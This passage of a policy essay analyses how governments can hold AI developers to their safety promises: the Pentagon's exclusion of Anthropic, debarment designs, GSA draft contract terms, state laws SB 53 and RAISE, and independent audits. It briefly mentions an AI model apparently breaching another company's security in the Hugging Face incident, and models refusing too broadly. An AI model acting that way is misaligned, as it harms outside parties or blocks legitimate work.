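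The Pentagon had replacements under contract almost immediately. xAI had accepted all lawful uses that month, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems on 27 February. Installing the replacements takes longer. The 180-day limit, which ran out at the start of September, suggests that officials expected some systems to need months of work, but it does not show when that work was finished.

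Even while the Pentagon was defending the exclusion in court, an agency inside it apparently wanted Anthropic's newest model. In April Anthropic began offering the model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Within weeks, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were using it and the White House budget office was preparing to let other agencies do so. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had told its staff to remove Anthropic's products the month before.

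A developer can therefore be replaceable when officials exclude it and hard to do without two months later.

### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

Anthropic's largest figures are forecasts it made in court. It estimated that if all the measures took full effect, its revenue from defence contractors and related clients would fall by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Nobody could test these forecasts, because Lin blocked most of the measures after 27 days. Anthropic also had good reason to emphasize the worst case, because it was asking for an urgent court order.

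The losses Anthropic had documented by then were smaller. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about the designation, as did some investors. It is not clear how many of the customers left.

Accounts differ on whether the government ended its contracts with Anthropic. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company after the designation. But in the California case, the government argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, and gave this as a reason the company did not need protection. Perhaps some contracts continued through the phase-out, or the Pentagon stopped using its contracts without formally ending them.

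Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic little. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, about 0.5% of the company's revenue of roughly $20 billion a year in early 2026. Most of the danger to the company came from Hegseth's announcement that military contractors could not deal with it at all. His lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory authority for this.

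Anthropic did much better than it had feared. The government cited reports of growing revenue in April and June, and in November the company went public at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Lin reasonably gave the revenue reports little weight because her order was already protecting the company. Nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without the dispute, which may even have helped, since many people moved from ChatGPT to Claude that spring. But the section 4713 designation remained in force throughout, so the results suggest that a leading developer could survive losing only its Pentagon business.

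### Punishing a company for keeping a restriction

The case is evidence against a simple version of the claim that leading AI developers are too big to debar. Hegseth excluded Anthropic even though it was one of the Pentagon's four main AI suppliers and was already working on the department's classified systems. He told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and he was probably right that they could replace Anthropic for most purposes.

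The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for keeping a restriction, but kept buying from xAI after two serious safety failures. Exclusion serves the buyer's aims, and in this case it pressured a developer to give up a promise.

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from an agency. It expects a 40% chance of exclusion if it keeps a restriction and a 5% chance if it drops the restriction. Keeping the restriction then costs the developer $35 million a year on average, and that cost rises with its sales to the agency.

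After users and staff objected, OpenAI said it would amend its Pentagon contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, yet the Pentagon did not exclude it. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". Perhaps officials accepted OpenAI's limit because it mostly repeated existing law, or perhaps they minded Anthropic's public defiance more than the limits it wanted. Either way, other developers could learn that it is safer to ask for a modest restriction after signing than to insist on a strong one before.

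Anthropic's two restrictions also differ from promises about testing or release because they limited what its customer could do. A promise to have outsiders test a model before release mainly constrains the developer, and a military buyer may well welcome the tests because it wants to know how the model behaves. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence that officials would punish a company for testing thoroughly, though they might be less tolerant of a promise to withhold a model that the military wants.

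Some safeguards fall between the two. Safety frameworks often require a developer to train a model to refuse help with biological weapons, and the D.C. Circuit listed such refusals by Claude among Anthropic's restrictions. A model that refuses too broadly could also refuse a government scientist working on a vaccine. Under the majority's reading, a secretary who disliked such a safeguard could try to treat it as a supply-chain risk, even if the developer had promised it publicly and no one suspected bad intent. The secretary would still have to find that no less intrusive measure would work. That should be difficult when the developer can supply a version suited to the work, as with the disease agency. But the majority accepted Hegseth's finding even though Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon leave.

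## Proposals for making records and exclusion work

Officials can exclude an AI developer quickly, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, but nothing reliably ties exclusion to broken safety promises. In 2025 Congress dropped one plan for a better record, the list of negative events for defence contractors. Six other proposals would change the size of the penalty, who decides on it, the legal force of the promise or the evidence that a developer broke it.

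### Bars that cover only part of a firm

In an article for Careers in Government, Richard Bistrong, whom the US government debarred after he broke the law against bribing foreign officials, proposed partial bars that the government might be more willing to use than full debarment. Officials could temporarily suspend a company's GSA schedule, a pre-arranged price list that many companies use to sell to all federal agencies. They would leave its large negotiated contracts in place, since users may depend on those for security or defence. They could also deny the company export licences for a limited time, perhaps only for the country where it paid the bribe.

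US rules already allow something like this, because an official can limit a debarment to particular divisions or products. The law professor Matthew Stephenson nevertheless doubted that partial bars were worth having. In *Is the “Too Big to Debar” Problem a Problem?* he asked what debarment is for, and considered three answers:

- *A larger penalty.* Debarment adds to what a firm loses through fines. But a bigger fine could cost the firm just as much, and the government would keep a supplier.
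- *Protection of the buyer.* A firm that cheated once may cheat again. But if the government cannot trust the firm, it should not keep buying from it under the largest contracts, where fraud is a greater risk.
- *A signal of disapproval.* The government announces that it does not deal with dishonest firms. A partial bar weakens the message, since the government is still dealing with the firm.

Bistrong (2015), in *Why Debarment Is Different*, replied that fines and lost contracts feel very different to salespeople. Headquarters pays a fine, and a salesperson can dismiss it as somebody else's problem. A bar on sales reduces the bonuses of whole teams, who then complain to colleagues abroad about the bribes that caused it. Stephenson asked why this would matter to an employee who would lose the job anyway if caught. The two eventually agreed that the effect would fall mainly on middle managers,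 who usually survive such a scandal but would lose business under a bar, and so have a reason to watch their staff. Stephenson found this logic "cogent" but was not sure it outweighed the harm to innocent people. Neither had data on whether partial bars change conduct.

Both of Stephenson's main objections are weaker for AI safety than for bribery. He preferred fines provided the law allows large enough ones, but California's maximum for breaking a safety framework is $1 million per violation. Trust can also depend on the task. If a developer skipped promised tests of its model's security, an agency could sensibly keep the model off classified networks while still using it to summarize public documents.

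Barring only one division of a developer would make less sense, because a developer usually sells the same few models through all its divisions. Barring the developer from new contracts or sensitive uses would be easier to justify. It would also spare the agencies that would find the model hardest to replace, although the developer may most want to keep those agencies' business.

A reader who commented on Stephenson's post suggested an even milder penalty, deducting points from a firm's bids. Suppose a developer's bid scores 90 out of 100 and a rival's scores 87. If officials deducted five points for a broken safety promise, the developer would lose the contract unless it lowered its price. No agency would lose access to a model it needed, so officials might impose the penalty fairly often.

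### A central list of debarred suppliers

In the United States, the agency that decides whether to exclude a firm is often one of its customers. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 gives the decision to a government minister and sets out the possible grounds. The process has five steps:

1. *Referral.* A department that suspects a supplier can notify the Debarment Review Service, a central team.
2. *Investigation.* Only a minister can start a formal investigation, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Debarment Review Service carries it out on the minister's behalf.
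3. *Decision.* The minister decides whether a ground for exclusion applies and whether the problem is likely to continue or recur.
4. *Listing.* The government publishes the supplier's name and the ground. Public bodies must exclude the supplier if the ground is mandatory, and may do so if it is discretionary.
5. *Appeal.* The supplier can go to court. If the minister made a mistake, the court can order payment of the costs of bids that the supplier lost because of it, as the UK government's debarment guidance explains.

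The UK regime covers subcontractors and foreign suppliers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Changes to the UK Procurement Regime in 2025*, so it could apply to an American developer that sells its model through a British cloud provider. The discretionary grounds for exclusion include professional misconduct that calls a supplier's integrity into question. This would probably cover a developer that lied to a ministry about its safety tests, but not one that openly rewrote its safety framework.

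The debarment powers took effect on 24 February 2025. More than 17 months later, the Ministry of Defence (2026) replied to a freedom-of-information request that "no suppliers have been added to the debarment list".

An empty list is a poor start, but there are possible explanations. Investigations take time, and the reply did not give the number under way. Public bodies can also exclude a supplier from a single competition without waiting for a minister. Or ministers may be as reluctant as American officials to exclude a firm that their colleagues rely on. A minister responsible for services across government might be even more reluctant than a debarring official at an agency that buys little from the firm, such as the EPA in BP's case.

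Deciding exclusions centrally also concentrates the power to misuse them. Published grounds and a right of appeal offer some protection, but the government can ask a court to hear sensitive evidence without the supplier present. According to the guidance, this should happen only in very limited circumstances, such as a listing on national security grounds. A developer in Anthropic's position might struggle to rebut evidence heard in its absence.

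### Safety terms in AI contracts

GSA spent much of 2026 drafting standard terms for AI contracts. These terms could have made safety promises part of the contract, but the March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), did more to limit suppliers' safety policies than to enforce them.

The draft gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", close to the wording that Anthropic had just refused to accept from the Pentagon. It prohibited a system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies" and overrode any supplier policy that conflicted with its terms. A safety framework is a supplier policy, so a developer could not have used its framework to justify a refusal.

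The draft did not require a supplier to retrain a model or change its weights, so refusals trained into the model could remain. But developers also use separate filters, which are not part of the weights, to block dangerous answers. A supplier might have had to switch these filters off for government users, even where they blocked help with biological weapons.

GSA published a revised version for comment on 17 June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, compared the two:

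| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI systems | Large language models, with exceptions such as those built into a word processor |
| Government's licence | Any lawful purpose | Only the purposes and work in the contract |
| Refusals based on supplier policy | Prohibited | Still prohibited |
| Weaker safeguards | Supplier must give notice within 7 days | The same |
| Developers that sell through another company | The main contractor answers for them | The main contractor must pass the terms on to them or get their written assurance |
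| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Supplier pays up to a cap, after a warning and a chance to fix the problem |

EPIC (2026), a privacy group, welcomed the removal of the "all lawful purposes" provision. But the ban on refusals remained, so an agency that stays within the purposes of its contract could still object when a supplier's policy blocks an answer.

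Two parts of the draft could help enforce safety promises. The duty to report weaker safeguards would give contracting officers a dated record of changes that a developer might otherwise make quietly. The terms would also cover developers that sell through resellers and cloud providers, so a developer could not avoid them by letting another company hold the contract.

But the draft makes suppliers pay for removing their systems only if they breach its "unbiased AI principles", which require truthful and politically neutral answers. A supplier whose model seemed partisan could lose the contract and have to pay for the removal, while one that weakened its protections against cyberattacks would have to send a notice. EPIC and three other groups objected that the principles are too vague to measure and that an administration could use them to put political pressure on developers.

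Comments closed on 3 August. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) left open whether GSA would then adopt the terms through a quick change to its own rules or through formal rulemaking.

A contract could make a supplier's own safety framework binding. Under the March draft, the agency and the supplier could agree to change several parts of the standard terms for a particular order, including the ban on refusals and the rules on changes to the system. They could then attach the framework to the order, so that it became part of the contract and no longer counted as a discretionary policy. The order could also require a senior executive to certify, for each new model, that the supplier had tested it as the framework requires, and to list any exceptions.

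Agencies would find it much easier to act on a false certificate than on a broken promise from a blog post, because false statements and breaches of contract can both lead to debarment.

The main difficulty is persuading either side to sign. Most offices would gain little from such a certificate, and a developer that charges 42 cents has little reason to accept new legal risk. GSA could partly solve this by putting the requirement in its standard terms for every developer, which would also stop a careless competitor from offering a simpler contract. The terms still wouldn't cover models a developer uses only internally, such as those in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

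### Laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply whether or not a developer sells to the government. California passed its law in September 2025, and New York passed its own in December, then amended it to be closer to California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model.

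California's and New York's laws differ on reporting deadlines and penalties, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). A developer must report a serious safety incident to California within 15 days but to New York within 72 hours. Both states cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, but New York's cap rises to $3 million for later ones. Under section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, the amount depends on the violation's severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A campaign group that finds a breach can therefore complain to the attorney general but cannot sue for the penalty itself.

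No developer is known to have paid a penalty under either law. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that looking into OpenAI and Anthropic was "a top priority for our office" (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). His office sued OpenAI two months later. The case is still at an early stage, so the penalty for a broken promise is not yet known.

The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in SB 53. According to Pho, the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A break-in that did no serious damage falls far below that level. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another company's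 security.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had opposed an earlier California bill and supported SB 53 only after the governor had signed it. Its change of position may be sincere, but a leading developer can also gain from a rule that its rivals must follow. OpenAI did not commit to monitoring its models in this way if the amendment failed.

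### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, writing that the law would formalize practices Anthropic already followed and would require companies to be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". Shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework. This was separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which a reader of the endorsement could easily have assumed the law would make enforceable.

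Gallagher sees this as a way around the law. On that reading, the compliance document sorts risks into tiers but does not commit Anthropic to particular safeguards for each tier. The detailed commitments stay in a policy that no one can enforce. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the compliance document, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

Anthropic gives a more ordinary account in its post on the compliance framework, describing much of the content as an evolution of what it had done for years. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also explains how Anthropic protects its model weights and responds to incidents. In version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it wants to keep that policy focused on its central measures and will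 use separate documents where legal requirements "exceed or differ from" them.

Both readings can be right. A state's list of required topics will rarely match a policy a company wrote for its own purposes, so a separate compliance document is sensible. But Anthropic could have included its most important safeguards in that document too, and leaving them out reduced its legal risk.

Even if the promise to pause had been in the compliance document, SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from withdrawing it in February. The law lets a developer change its statutory framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

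A legal duty can lead even a well-meaning company to promise less. Suppose a strict promise would bring a developer $3 million of extra business, and the developer expects a 20% chance of having to break it. If a breach would cost $10 million in lost trust, the expected cost is $2 million and the promise is worth making. If the law adds $8 million in fines, legal fees and management time to the cost of a breach, the expected cost rises to $3.6 million and the developer leaves the promise out. The same law makes the developer more likely to keep the promises it still makes.

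A minimum standard would limit this retreat, because a developer could not leave out what the law required. Gallagher compares AI with accounting, where companies follow rules written by an independent board under a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark make a similar proposal, in which the government would define the results it wants and license private bodies to work out the technical methods. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, has argued that the flexibility of SB 53 is a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define good practice. That is a good argument against writing detailed tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring every framework to name a threshold, a safeguard and the person who decides.

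California may be able to do some of this without a new law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note that the state still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. They also see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules, and by that standard the law can be useful before anyone pays a fine.

### A certain fine and an unlikely exclusion

The formula for exclusion makes it possible to compare these penalties. Suppose a developer sells $100 million a year to the government and keeps 10% of that as profit. A three-year exclusion would then cost it $30 million. Assume that someone is certain to detect the breach:

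| Penalty | Loss if imposed | Chance that officials impose it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine under SB 53 | $1 million | 100% | $1 million |
| Full exclusion | $30 million | 2% | $0.6 million |
| Full exclusion | $30 million | 5% | $1.5 million |
| Bar on a third of sales | $10 million | 30% | $3 million |

Exclusion deters more than the certain fine if its probability is above about 3.3%. The partial bar has the largest effect in the table, even though it costs the firm much less than full exclusion, because officials are assumed to be six times as likely to impose it as they are to impose full exclusion in the 5% case. This is the best argument for Bistrong's proposal, but it depends entirely on that assumption, which nobody has tested.

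The fine is not certain, since the attorney general has to bring a case and win it. It could also be larger, up to $20 million if a court treated 20 skipped tests as 20 violations.

All four expected costs are small compared with what a developer might gain. If skipping a test lets a developer launch a month earlier, and that is worth $50 million, even a guaranteed three-year exclusion would not deter it. A fine proportional to the developer's total revenue could.

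### Independent auditors

Every entry in that table depends on somebody discovering the breach. SB 53 has no systematic way to detect breaches and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, an objection raised in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). New York's law doesn't require audits either.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework, and examines its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A contracting officer in any state could then read both, as could a customer or journalist.

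The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to work out how such audits should operate. Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, launched the non-profit in January 2026. His *The Launch of AVERI* defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". This is broader than the Illinois audit because it includes voluntary promises, so it would cover Anthropic's scaling policy as well as its compliance document.

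AVERI proposes four levels of assurance. An auditor at the lowest level gets limited access and can offer only limited confidence, while higher levels require more access and more thorough checks, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. The levels would help a buyer interpret a clean report, because an auditor who saw only the finished model and the developer's documents could easily miss a test that staff had skipped. Brundage also wants auditors to examine whole companies, not just individual models (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). Many promises concern security, staff and internal use, which a test of a single model cannot reveal.

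At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million target, which would fund 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. That budget is about $460,000 per person per year, and at that rate the $7.5 million would support all 14 staff for about 14 months. AVERI's donors include foundations, an AI insurance company and employees of AI companies. It accepts free use of models from the leading developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026).

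These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest but leave others. Employees who donate may own shares in a company that AVERI's standards would affect, and an insurer may profit if audits become common. Both are much less worrying than a developer paying for its own audit, as Illinois will require. The Illinois law prohibits certain conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A state could reduce this problem by collecting a fee from developers and choosing the auditor itself.

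Gallagher's objection is harder to answer because auditing cannot make an empty promise meaningful, and a developer with a vague framework will pass more easily than one with a demanding one. Publishing the standard alongside the result would help careful readers, but many buyers will see only that the developer passed. Audits therefore have to be combined with minimum standards, which themselves have to be audited.

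AVERI has done more to design an audit system than to run one, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Until then, arrangements such as OpenAI's pilot with four outside groups depend on the developer's consent. According to The Decoder, Brundage hopes business customers and insurers will demand audits without waiting for legislation. An insurer has more reason than most customers to care about harm to outsiders, because it may have to pay for it. But it will care only about harm a court could hold the developer liable for, and only up to the policy's limit.

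### More suppliers

Stevenson and Wagoner, quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter, concluded that the United States "must begin to diversify its portfolio of federal contractors" to make the threat of debarment believable. Adding a second AI model is much easier than adding a second maker of fighter jets, but it still costs money.

Suppose an agency spends $5 million a year on one model, and switching to another in a hurry would cost $20 million. It could pay $1 million a year to keep a second model approved, tested and in light use, which would cut the cost of switching to $2 million. Over three years, it would spend $3 million to save $18 million if it had to switch, which is worthwhile for the agency alone only if the chance of switching is above one in six. An agency that puts the chance at 5% will not pay, even though a credible threat of exclusion would benefit everyone else, so the money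 would probably have to come from a central budget.

GSA's draft terms would be a less expensive way to make it easier for agencies to bring in a second supplier. They require suppliers to use open formats and to let agencies export their data, conversation histories and custom files in a form that another system can read. The March version also prohibited proprietary technology that makes an agency dependent on one vendor. Agencies would still need new security approvals and staff training.

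An agency can reasonably prefer to buy from one supplier. It goes through one security review, trains its staff on one system and may get a lower price for a larger order. When something fails, the agency knows who has to fix it. Each additional supplier also holds government data and gives attackers another possible way in.

Buying from one supplier also gives that supplier more to lose. In the earlier example, a sole supplier with $30 million at stake and a 5% chance of exclusion faces an expected cost of $1.5 million. If two suppliers share the work equally and the chance rises to 20%, each faces $3 million. With four suppliers and a 25% chance, each faces about $1.9 million. In this example, adding a second supplier doubles the expected cost because it makes exclusion much more likely, but each further supplier mostly reduces what the others stand to lose.

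A bill to make debarment mandatory after foreign bribery passed the House in 2010 but died in the Senate. In *Mandatory Debarment for FCPA Violations?*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin argued that officials should not use debarment to increase the punishment for past crimes. This objection to the purpose of exclusion is correct about current law, but it does not apply to diversification, because having two suppliers also protects an agency if one of them goes bankrupt, raises its prices or turns out to be untrustworthy.

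A more troubling objection is that diversification makes threats of exclusion more believable whatever their purpose, including threats like the Pentagon's against Anthropic. Having more suppliers will help officials who want to make developers give up safeguards, so diversification is safer where the law limits the grounds for exclusion and a court can review those grounds.
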